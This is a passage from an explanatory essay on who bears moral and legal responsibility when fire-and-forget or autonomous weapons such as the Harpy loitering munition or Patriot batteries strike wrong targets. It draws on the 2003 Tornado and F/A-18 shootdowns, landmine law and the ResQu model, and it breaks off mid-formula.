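# Who is responsible for a fire-and-forget autonomous weapon, and what changes if machines build machines

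## Fire-and-forget weapons and what it means to be responsible for one

A fire-and-forget weapon needs no human input after launch to reach and strike a target. The term comes from missile guidance, and most of these weapons are homing missiles that a person aims at a particular target. A smaller and more disputed group also selects its targets after launch. If one of those weapons kills the wrong people, nobody steered it or chose those people as targets. Lawyers, soldiers and philosophers have argued since the 2000s about who, if anyone, is responsible for such deaths.

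A common view is that someone is always responsible for a fire-and-forget weapon, because people built it and a person launched it. Whether that view holds depends on what "responsible" means and how much those people decided. It would be harder to defend if there were machine-built machines, meaning machines that other machines design, make, configure and activate with no person approving any of these steps.

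### Homing on a target and choosing one

The Javelin, an American anti-tank missile that a soldier fires from the shoulder, is a typical homing missile. The soldier finds a tank through a heat-sensitive sight and marks it, and the seeker (the sensor in the missile's nose) locks on to the tank's infrared image before the soldier fires. In flight, the missile keeps comparing what its seeker detects with that image and corrects its course until it hits. Other missiles start from coordinates or radar measurements instead of an image, and use gyroscopes, accelerometers or satellite navigation to get close to the target. Militaries value these missiles because the soldier can take cover immediately after firing, whereas someone guiding a bomb with a laser has to stay near the target until impact.

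A person firing a Javelin chooses the particular tank it will hit, whereas an autonomous weapon system selects its own target. A 2023 US Department of Defense directive defines such a system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats this wording as the standard view, which the Red Cross and many campaigners share in substance. The directive classes ordinary fire-and-forget missiles separately, as "semi-autonomous", because a human has identified their targets. The Pentagon is revising the directive but had released no new version by late September 2026, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

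According to the Red Cross, as reported in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, an autonomous weapon selects targets by comparing sensor readings of heat, movement, shape or speed with a target profile, the sensor pattern that triggers an attack. People therefore decide what kind of thing the weapon will attack, but not which particular ones. The chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons made a similar distinction in September 2026. In the UN's automatic transcript, he distinguishes between a particular formation that the people planning an attack have themselves identified and a class of targets within which the system determines what to hit. A weapon that chooses targets within a class counts as autonomous, however carefully people defined the class.

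People and software can share the choice of target in a single attack. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Outlook India, found that human operators directed the drone to the gas station and that software on board then selected a specific object, probably the propane tanks. This reconstruction calls for some caution because it relies on wreckage and the judgement of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also points out that public information does not always show how far people took part in a given attack.

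The US definition is very broad. Lundgren and Wood note that it includes missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar emissions, and even landmines, some of which armies have had for decades. It also includes weapons that an operator can watch and override. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that shoots at any moving object within an area. The commander can switch it off, but it still selects and engages targets on its own, and it reacts far faster than the commander can. The hard case for responsibility is an autonomous weapon that is also fire-and-forget, which nobody can switch off after launch.

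States have not agreed on a binding definition. The closest they have come is a text that the UN expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. It largely follows the American wording, but adds that the weapon must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood find this too broad as well, since falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill people. The chair called the text a "working characterization", and it is non-binding, as The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported. A treaty conference in November agreed on two more years of work, but not on the binding rules that many countries had asked for.

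A bill in the U.S. Congress refers to weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets on their own. Because the list uses "or" instead of "and", a literal reader could count the Javelin as autonomous. The missile engages a target without help, even though it never selects one.

Some philosophers want a much stricter definition. Taddeo and Blanchard, whom Lundgren and Wood quote, describe an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states and perhaps its own rules. Lundgren and Wood object that this prejudges the later debates. An agent is something that others can reasonably hold responsible for its genuine choices, and a weapon that rewrites its own rules is by its nature close to unpredictable, so the definition already partly answers the question of human responsibility. The American definition leaves that question open, which is a good reason to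 use it despite its breadth.

### The people behind one launch

Nobody decides everything about an autonomous weapon's attack. The decisions fall to people in at least seven roles.

| Role | What this person or body decides |
|---|---|
| Designer | Which sensors, range and warhead the weapon has, and which settings, if any, its user will be able to change |
| Programmer | How the software turns sensor readings into a match with the target profile, and what the weapon does if it finds no match |
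| Manufacturer | Which components to accept, how to test each unit, and when a unit is fit to ship |
| Buyer, usually a defence ministry | Whether to acquire the weapon, and what human control to demand in the contract |
| Legal reviewer | Whether the armed forces may lawfully use the weapon at all, and within what limits |
| Commander | Whether to use it in this operation, where, against what, and with what precautions |
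| Operator | Which settings to enter, and whether to launch at this moment |

The buyer's influence goes beyond choosing a weapon. During procurement, states specify how people and the machine will interact and carry out their legal reviews, according to the listing for a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute briefing on the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state party that acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Not every state has joined the protocol. Turkey, for example, stated in September that it is not a party.

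One person or firm may hold several of the seven roles. A single firm may design, program and build a weapon, and a single soldier may act as commander and operator. The roles can also be spread across many people and firms. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the UN expert group, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of "one or more weapons and technological components", and those components may come from firms that never meant to make a weapon. Investigators identified the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone as an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial product that robot makers also buy.

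The people in this same chain know different things. The designer and the programmer know how the weapon responds to a given signal, but not where or when it will encounter one. The operator knows where it will be used and may know very little about the software. Much of the discussion of blame below stems from this difference in knowledge.

How much the operator decides depends on the weapon's configuration, meaning the settings a user can change before launch, such as area, duration, target type and mode. A user who limits a weapon to attacking tanks within a few square kilometres for half an hour has made a good part of the targeting decision in advance. The user of a non-configurable weapon can only decide whether to launch it, because its makers fixed everything else. Real weapons vary in how configurable they are, and a much-discussed test case is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition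 that flies over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it.

### Causing a death, answering for it, deserving blame for it

"Responsible" has three meanings in these arguments, and people switch between them. A person or body is causally responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it, and answerable for it if a rule or role requires them to account for it. Neither requires fault. They are blameworthy if they deserve moral blame for the outcome. Saying that someone is always responsible for what a weapon does can therefore mean that some human caused the harm, that some human must answer for it, or that some human deserves blame for it.

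Even with a simple homing missile, a person can cause a death without being to blame for it. Suppose a soldier fires a Javelin at an enemy tank on a road that the unit has watched all morning and found empty. While the missile is in flight, a man who has been hiding in a cellar climbs out beside the tank, and the explosion kills him. The soldier caused his death, and the army's rules may require the commander to report and explain it. But nobody in the unit had reason to act differently, so nobody deserves blame.

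For any weapon that people have built and launched, the causal claim is nearly always true, so it settles very little. The causal chain runs from the operator back through all seven roles to the legislators who approved the funding. Whether someone must answer depends on whether a rule names someone, and a legislature can write such a rule. Many legal systems, for example, make a company that stores explosives pay for the damage if they go off, even if the company took every precaution. But a legislature cannot make a person deserve blame, only order courts to treat someone as if they did.

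States, as well as individuals, can be answerable. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, even when a soldier exceeds orders. The articles require no fault unless the broken rule itself does. Convicting a person of a crime, however, normally requires proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Command responsibility extends criminal liability to superiors, but only if they failed to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. A state can therefore owe reparations for an unlawful strike even if no court could convict anyone for it. Whether this satisfies the claim that "someone" must answer is open to dispute, because a state can pay compensation without any official having to explain anything.

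Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who held that force and ignorance can excuse a person. The first condition is control, which means that the person could have acted otherwise and that doing so would have made a difference. The second is knowledge, which means that the person knew what the act was likely to cause, or should have known. Including "should have known" stops people from escaping blame by deliberately staying ignorant.

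The cellar case fails the knowledge condition, but it is an ordinary accident of war rather than a responsibility gap. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone should be to blame, but nobody had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed. When a weapon attacks a column of refugees, it does what would be a crime if a soldier had chosen to do it, so people have good reason to look for a culprit. If everyone in all seven roles was careful and no one could have foreseen the attack, there is a responsibility gap.

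The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which was about learning machines in general. He argued that the maker or operator of a machine is traditionally responsible for what it does because that person can control and predict it. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour, so its maker and operator can no longer predict it, even in principle, and it would be unjust to blame them for what it does. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with a gap that the traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. The blame cannot simply pass to the machine either, because on Lundgren and Wood's understanding of agency, only the systems of advanced science fiction could bear it.

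Matthias's argument depends heavily on machines learning in use, but many autonomous weapons don't learn. A landmine does not, and a missile that homes on radar emissions can launch with the same program it had when it left the factory. Lundgren and Wood add that a weapon that did learn in the field could almost certainly not go through the testing the law requires. With a fixed program, the uncertainty comes mostly from the surroundings. As Anews puts it, the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when or where. But the operator usually knows about this uncertainty, and someone who launches a weapon knowing that they cannot tell what it will hit has knowingly risked other people's lives. That looks like enough knowledge for some blame, even if the particular death came as a surprise.

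The entry *Warfare* suggests that the operator may be a better candidate for culpability than a tool, having decided to use the weapon, but that blaming the operator may seem unfair when the weapon does something unpredictable. Both judgements seem right, but for different operators. An operator who has read in the manual that the weapon confuses buses with tanks, and who launches it beside a bus route, has little ground to object to being blamed. Another operator may receive a sealed weapon with no settings, a clean test record and an assurance that it attacks only tanks. If that assurance turns out to be false, deciding who is to blame means asking who gave it and what they knew.

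## The Harpy munition: what its user decides, and what is left if nothing can be configured

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead, that searches for air-defence radars by their transmissions and attacks them. Israel developed it in the 1980s and 1990s, and its maker, the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), has sold versions to China, India, South Korea and Turkey. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, lists "Fire and Forget" among the weapon's highlights and calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". The user still makes several targeting decisions before launch, so we can remove them one at a time and see what remains.

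The Harpy exists because radar crews try to survive by keeping their radars off much of the time and moving them between transmissions. An attacker may therefore know that a radar is in the area without knowing where it is. IAI advertises that an army can launch the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". In that situation, nobody could pick the particular radar before launch.

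### One mission

The crew works from a truck behind the battle zone. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), the operator designates a loitering area, and the Harpy flies there by a programmed route or satellite coordinates. It then circles and compares the radar signals it receives with a stored set of frequency bands. If a signal matches, the weapon homes in on the transmitter and destroys it. If the signal stops during the attack, the weapon can break off and resume circling. Public descriptions do not make clear who loads the frequency bands, though an air force that knows its enemy's radars would presumably want to do so itself.

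| Stage | What the makers fixed | What the user sets | What the weapon determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Range, endurance and warhead | Place, time and number of weapons | Nothing |
| Flight | How it navigates | The route or coordinates | Small corrections to its course |
| Loitering | How it flies while searching | The area to search | Where in the area it is at a given moment |
| Detection | The seeker and the method of matching signals | The frequency bands, if the user can load them | Whether a signal matches, and so which radar to attack |
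| Attack | The steep dive, the fuse and the rule for breaking off | Nothing | When to dive, and whether the signal has stopped |

Someone who chooses where to send a Harpy and which frequencies it will search for has made a judgement about targets. They have decided what class of objects to attack in that place, and the weapon selects the particular radar. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, concludes that the last human decision is to launch the missile and that this is not a targeting judgement, which seems too strong.

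The Harpy also cannot check what is near the radar, because its seeker detects only radio signals. The operator of IAI's later Harop can look at the target through the weapon's camera and call off the attack. A radar crew may save itself from a Harpy by switching the radar off, but civilians nearby have no such protection.

All this describes the Harpy as its maker advertises it. Bode and Watts could not verify whether any army has used it in an autonomous mode, and they note that IAI developed a data link for it in the early 2000s. In 2015 an IAI spokesperson told Saxon by e-mail that "there is always a man-in-the-loop in all target acquisition processes", which contradicted the company's promotional material describing a weapon that found and attacked radars autonomously.

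### A missile with a target already chosen

The American HARM missile attacks the same kind of radar as the Harpy, but a person directs it at a target before it leaves the aircraft. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that a person activates a missile like HARM after choosing its target, but activates an autonomous weapon before it has one.

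The time between launch and impact also matters. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* gives the HARM a flight time of about four and a half minutes and a range of 55 miles, and the Harpy two and a half hours and more than 300 miles. IAI now advertises nine hours, presumably for a newer version. A pilot who has checked for civilians near a radar can be fairly sure that the result is still accurate four minutes later. After nine hours, a convoy of refugees may have stopped beside the radar.

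Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, argue that people can control a fire-and-forget weapon even though they cannot recall it. A thrown rock cannot be recalled either. On their account, control comes from training that teaches operators how the weapon will behave in a given environment and where its limits lie, so they can use it appropriately. This is convincing for a HARM. The user of a Harpy also needs a forecast of what will be in the search area for hours after launch, and training in the weapon does not provide that.

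### Taking the settings away

Some weapons give their users more to decide than the Harpy does. IAI sells a smaller munition that can operate with a person in the loop or, "as an option", fully autonomously, and its operator can abort an attack and try again. A user who chooses the autonomous mode can be asked why no person was supervising the weapon. If IAI removed the choice of mode and the link that lets a person abort, the munition would be much like the Harpy that the brochure describes.

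If the factory then fixes the frequency bands, the makers decide what counts as an enemy radar for every customer and every war. If a civilian airport's radar transmits within one of those bands, a user who knows this can no longer exclude that radar from the targets and has to keep the weapon out of range of the airport.

If the time limit is also removed, the weapon searches until its fuel runs out. An officer who can vouch for a valley for one hour could responsibly use the version with a time limit, but would need to vouch for all nine hours to use this one. The Pentagon had a similar worry about LOCAAS, a munition designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of approved targets. Work reports that it passed its tests but that the department never fielded it, because its leaders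 thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

Finally, the makers fix the search area. Every unit flies 100 kilometres in the direction it is pointing and circles there. The user has no settings left, but still chooses where the weapon searches by deciding where to park the truck and which way to point it. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 2)*, writes that if a weapon cannot take new orders, humans direct it only through its initial programming. For a weapon like this one, the user also directs it by launching it, because the same program has very different effects over an empty desert and over a town.

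Every launch happens at some place and time, so no designer can remove the choice of where and when. But a commander can take that choice from the operator by ordering a launch from a certain road at four in the morning, and the operator can then only obey or refuse. Horowitz and Scharre describe an extreme version, in which a person in a room presses a button whenever a light comes on, and a weapon fires each time. The person has no idea why the weapon is being fired or at what, and Horowitz and Scharre call this control "far from meaningful".

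The operator of a sealed weapon differs from the person in that room by knowing about the weapon. The operator does not need to read the source code, but does need to know roughly what the weapon attacks, how far and how long it flies, and which things it is known to confuse. Horowitz and Scharre allow people to rely on decisions that others have made, as pilots do when they bomb a target someone else selected, provided that this does not become "blind trust".

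Refusal also matters more as operators have fewer settings to choose. An operator who could once have drawn the search area to exclude the airport must now either accept the danger to it or not launch. Someone who cannot find out what a weapon does has a reason to refuse to launch it, and can deserve blame for launching it anyway. How much blame they deserve depends on how free they were to refuse. A private soldier under fire, with a direct order and no time to ask questions, has much less freedom than the officer who gave the order.

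### The duties to review and to take precautions

The First Additional Protocol places duties at both ends of this chain, starting with the Article 36 review when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon. Reviewers can approve a configurable weapon on conditions that users meet through its settings, such as a one-hour limit or the exclusion of frequencies that civil aviation uses. If the weapon can't be configured, they can only restrict where and when it is launched, or reject it. They therefore have to assess in advance what the weapon might encounter anywhere in its full search area during its full endurance, which the operator would otherwise have assessed on the day.

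The designers and the buyer also have more to do. Because nobody can add a setting in the field, the designers have to build in every limit the weapon will ever have, such as a timer that ends the search. The buyer has to demand those limits before signing the contract, along with results from tests in places like those where its forces will fight.

Article 36 is a weak guarantee that someone will be held responsible for a bad review. It binds the state without naming an official, and it does not require the state to publish the result. It also does not bind Israel or two of the four buyers named above, India and Turkey, because they are not parties to the protocol.

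Article 57 covers the attack itself. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Most of these rules are widely accepted as customary law, which also binds states outside the protocol.

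The duty to cancel an attack is difficult to apply to a fire-and-forget weapon, because nobody can call off a Harpy without a data link once it is in the air. The planner must therefore account for this before launch, under the duty to choose suitable means. A planner who can see that circumstances may change during the flight should pick a weapon that someone can call off, wait for a better moment, or not attack.

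A programmer who wrote the matching software years ago did not, on an ordinary reading, plan or decide upon any particular attack. When decisions move to the factory, the duties of Article 57 therefore stay with the user, who now has fewer ways to carry them out. The law never requires anyone to launch a weapon whose effects they cannot judge, so this is less unfair to the user than it may look. But if the user had good reason to trust a false assurance from the makers or reviewers, the blame may lie with those who gave it instead. Whether a court could convict any of these people is a separate question, and so is whether a new treaty should cap the area and duration of such searches.

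### Writing the decision down beforehand

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that commanders write an "advance control directive" before launching any autonomous weapon that will operate where they cannot intervene. The directive would record each person's part. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want or refuse if they became unable to decide.

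Preparing the directive matters as much as the directive itself. Commanders would simulate likely missions with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. The simulation would slow down a weapon that reacts faster than people can follow, and speed up one that does nothing for hours, as a circling Harpy may. The directive would then describe the weapon, the conditions it can operate in and the missions the commander authorises. It would also record the legal obligations, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, safety procedures, what to do with damaged units, and what data to keep for later review.

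One of Devitt's nine headings deals directly with responsibility, separating the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. For a Harpy, the manufacturer would be responsible for how the weapon matches signals, and the commander for the search area and launch time. For a weapon that cannot be configured, almost every technical entry would be the manufacturer's, but the commander would still have to record where the weapon may be used, for what purpose, and based on what information.

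Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that medical care directives do not affect the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a limited set of actions, and that it will not deviate from what was agreed. This is a good answer for the weapon's own behaviour, but not for changes around the target, such as refugees stopping beside the radar.

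A signature can't give anyone knowledge or control either. Devitt accepts that a commander who received only partial information could not be morally responsible for the result. A signed directive would make somebody answerable. It would also be good evidence of what they knew, so it could clear a commander whom the manufacturer had misled. But an army could use it to blame a junior officer who had little say. Devitt borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for people in that position.

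### A hundred launches

A directive for a single launch can also leave out the risk that builds up over many launches. Suppose that each launch of a non-configurable weapon has a 2% chance of striking a wrong target, independently of the others. (This figure is an illustration, not an estimate for the Harpy.) The operator of one weapon can expect it to go right, but the chance that 100 launches all go right is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance of at least one wrong strike is therefore about 87%, and the average number of wrong strikes is two. A wrong strike becomes more likely than not at 35 launches.

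So the official who approves 100 launches can foresee harm that none of the 100 operators expects. The official cannot know which launch will go wrong, but that is no more an excuse than it is for a factory owner who knows that a machine will injure about two workers a year, but not which ones.

The official may foresee the harm and still not be to blame, because the alternatives may be worse. Work cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of those misidentifications. If the other available method had an error rate of 5%, 100 attacks would produce an average of five wrong strikes instead of two. If a weapon with a camera and a human check had an error rate of 0.5%, the official would have to explain why saving money or time was worth one or two additional wrong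 strikes.

The assumption that errors are independent also matters, because the weapons probably all run the same software. At the opposite extreme, there is a 2% chance that a shared flaw sends all 100 to wrong targets and a 98% chance that none goes astray. The average is still two wrong strikes, but the official will probably see none and has accepted a small risk of a massacre. If errors are independent, one wrong strike is little evidence about the next launch, but if the weapons may share a flaw, it is a strong reason to stop. Anyone who hears of the strike and carries on despite that possibility has a much weaker excuse than the first operator had. Real weapons probably fall between these extremes.

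This narrows the responsibility gap for weapons whose error rate is known. Somebody with control over the programme knew that wrong strikes were likely and accepted them, and can be asked to justify that decision. If the justification is good, people will have died without anyone deserving blame, but someone will still have made the decision knowingly. The gap is wider when careful testing showed no sign of the error.

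An army can also overlook the total risk by dividing up the approvals. If 100 officers each approve one launch, each considers only a 2% risk rather than the combined risk of 87%. Devitt suggests that a higher commander should understand the directive for every autonomous capability under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. If that duty covered the number of launches as well as each weapon's behaviour, one identifiable person would have to consider the whole programme.

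### The comparison with landmines

Landmines have raised these questions for much longer. A simple pressure mine has no settings, and the soldier who lays it chooses only where and when. It may explode decades after that last human decision. Brookings describes radar-hunting loitering munitions as "a kind of airborne mine", so an account of responsibility that works for a Harpy with no settings should also work for mines.

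The American CAPTOR, a sea mine that the navy fielded in 1979, shows that people can use a weapon responsibly even if it attacks long after they deploy it. It was a capsule anchored in deep water that listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one. Work considers the risk of a mistaken attack to have been extremely low, because there were no civilian objects below the surface, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The people who laid it could not correct it afterwards, but they knew what it would attack and had chosen a place where almost nothing else could set it off.

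A soldier who buries an anti-personnel mine in a path that farmers use also knows what it will do. If it kills a farmer ten years later, the delay is no excuse, because the death was foreseeable when the soldier chose the path. A soldier who fenced and mapped a minefield around a base is harder to blame if, twenty years later, a flood carries away the fence and some of the mines, and one of them kills a child. That soldier helped to cause the death but took reasonable care.

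Somebody may still have to answer for it. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines requires each party to clear the mined areas under its jurisdiction or control, normally within ten years, no matter who laid the mines. A government can therefore be answerable for mines that a defeated enemy left behind, even though it neither caused the danger nor deserves blame for it.

According to Brookings, two of the reasons for the ban are that these mines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and that they can last for decades. By 1997 every defence ministry had reason to expect that a large stock of them would kill civilians, even if most individual mines never did. The states that joined the convention responded by giving up the whole class of weapon rather than relying on each soldier to choose a safe spot.

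The Harpy is better than an anti-personnel mine in two respects. It searches for hours, whereas a mine can stay active for decades, and a signal on a military radar frequency is much better evidence of a military target than a footstep. However, people can fence off a mine because it stays where it was put, and they can't do that with the ground a Harpy flies over. The Harpy's advantage in identifying military targets also depends on its target profile. Brookings notes that armies increasingly use loitering munitions against people. If a non-configurable version had the shape of a human body as its fixed target profile, its user could avoid killing civilians only by launching it where no civilians would be.

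## The Patriot shootings of 2003: how much of the decision was the crew's

The crew of a Patriot, an American air-defence system, has much more to decide than the user of a weapon that nobody can configure or recall. The crew can change some of the system's settings and can decline to fire. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews nevertheless shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within two weeks, killing three airmen. Investigators published enough about both shootings for outsiders to judge how much of each decision the crews made themselves.

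A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its computer compares each object's flight path with stored criteria for different threats, and according to MIT Technology Review the crew sees the result as an icon on a screen. The battery also uses "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, said the Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars as the HARM does.

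### One minute to judge a Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their IFF query got no reply. They launched, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide.

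The RAF Board of Inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because its path was changing and the computer would have reclassified it. So the crew had some control over the outcome, but nearly everything they knew about the object came from the computer, which had misclassified it.

The label was wrong partly because its criteria were broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent also met them. The RAF Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's silence then seemed to confirm the label. Ground staff had found its encrypted IFF mode working before the flight, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

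All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the battery's computer. The RAF Board judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely, though they may not have helped if the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The battery may have had trouble getting the codes because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the airspace.

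The table sets out where these factors came from. The last column is an inference from the inquiry, not one of its findings.

| Factor | Where it came from | What the crew could do in that minute |
|---|---|---|
| Broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | The programming of the Patriot's computer | Wait and see whether the label changed |
| No IFF reply | A fault in the Tornado, which its own crew did not know about | Nothing |
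| Missing codes for the unencrypted mode | Poor links between the battery and its headquarters | Probably nothing |
| No wider picture of the airspace | Equipment still in transit | Ask the neighbouring battery, if there was time |
| Permission to fire in self-defence | The rules of engagement | Hold fire, since the rules allowed a shot without requiring one |
| A habit of firing early and trusting the system | Doctrine and training | Hold fire, against their training |
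| A flight path within the battery's reach | Airspace procedures that ignored where the batteries were | Nothing |

The crew decided to launch, but other people had created most of the conditions that made launching look right. The crew's only real alternative was to hold fire, which could have got them killed if the icon had been correct. Their training had also concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on false alarms.

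### Two batteries make the same mistake

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. In his last e-mail home, he had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003). US Central Command, which ran the war, took more than 20 months to release a summary of what happened. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook his plane for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. Each report made the crews at the other sites more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

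An unofficial copy of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* gives a different version, in which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and someone violated procedures. If that is accurate, the battery may have launched its missiles when the centre had ordered it only to get ready. It would then matter a great deal whether a soldier or an automatic mode fired them, but the newspaper accounts do not settle this.

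Agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would have been, because both belonged to the same kind of system and whatever misled one could easily mislead the other. If each battery mistook one aircraft in a thousand for a missile (an illustrative figure) and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about only one aircraft in a million. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) describes one way the batteries could have shared an error. When Patriot radars close to each other follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce "ghost tracks" that look like the paths of ballistic missiles. This is still a hypothesis, since Central Command's summary did not explain the error, but if it is right, the operators treated one fault as several separate pieces of evidence.

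Information from outside the system could still stop a launch. *Blue On Blue*, a Texas television investigation (Riggs 2004), reported that a crew nearly fired on a Navy F-18 before a shout from an employee of Raytheon, the Patriot's main contractor, stopped them.

### Who knew about the risk

The crews had little reason to expect a false alarm, although other people already knew about the Patriot's faults. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that acknowledged that the low reliability of identification was already known and advised crews to operate the Patriot manually. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who says operational tests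 had shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operators' training.

The number of friendly flights made mistakes likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the computer had recognised every missile and mislabelled only one flight in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been wrong. A crew looking at one icon could not have worked this out, but a headquarters that knew how many aircraft it was sending up could have. The headquarters was in much the same position as an official who approves a hundred launches of a loitering munition.

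The Defense Science Board also criticised how the Army ran the system. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and crews learned to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, when there is no time to question each alarm, but friendly flights in Iraq outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

Ding traces some of these problems to at least 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernise the Patriot's software. The developers put off most user feedback until the system was nearly complete, when it was too late to change the basic design. John Hawley, who has worked on how Patriot crews interact with their equipment for more than 35 years, considers this way of buying weapons the biggest obstacle to safer performance in Iraq.

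The military disciplined nobody for either shooting. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence by the crew in the Tornado case and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF. The RAF Board listed eight groups of contributing factors, five of them on the Patriot side. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. In the Navy case, Central Command decided that disciplinary action was not warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible either. *Incident 445*, an AI Incident Database entry on White's death, lists a news report about a woman who sued Raytheon over a friendly-fire death in Iraq.

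Many people therefore helped cause these deaths, and two governments answered for them insofar as they published explanations. Clearing the crews seems right, at least for the Tornado, where the inquiry's findings are detailed enough to judge. But someone else may still have deserved blame. An official who knew what the tests had revealed, had the authority to act on it and did nothing would have had both control and knowledge. The published findings neither identify such an official nor rule one out. Until someone has investigated this, it is too early to call the case a responsibility gap.

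A similar failure happened in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was sailing with and narrowly missed another. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Navy investigators found a rapid series of missteps, but also a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

### A formula for the human share

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control to fix the Patriot's problems. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time and information with which to overrule the computer. A human's contribution therefore depends on having enough time and information, as well as being present to press the button.

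Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to measure this contribution. They start from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. They define the human share of responsibility for an outcome Z as

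Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the total uncertainty about what the human and machine will do together. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The top line is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows all the machine's variables, and in the model this remainder can only come from the human. The share ranges from 0, when the machine's variables determine the outcome, to 1, when they give no information about it.

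For a weapon that labels targets and leaves the decision to an operator, the formula becomes simpler. If Y is the machine's label and X is the operator's decision to engage or not, then

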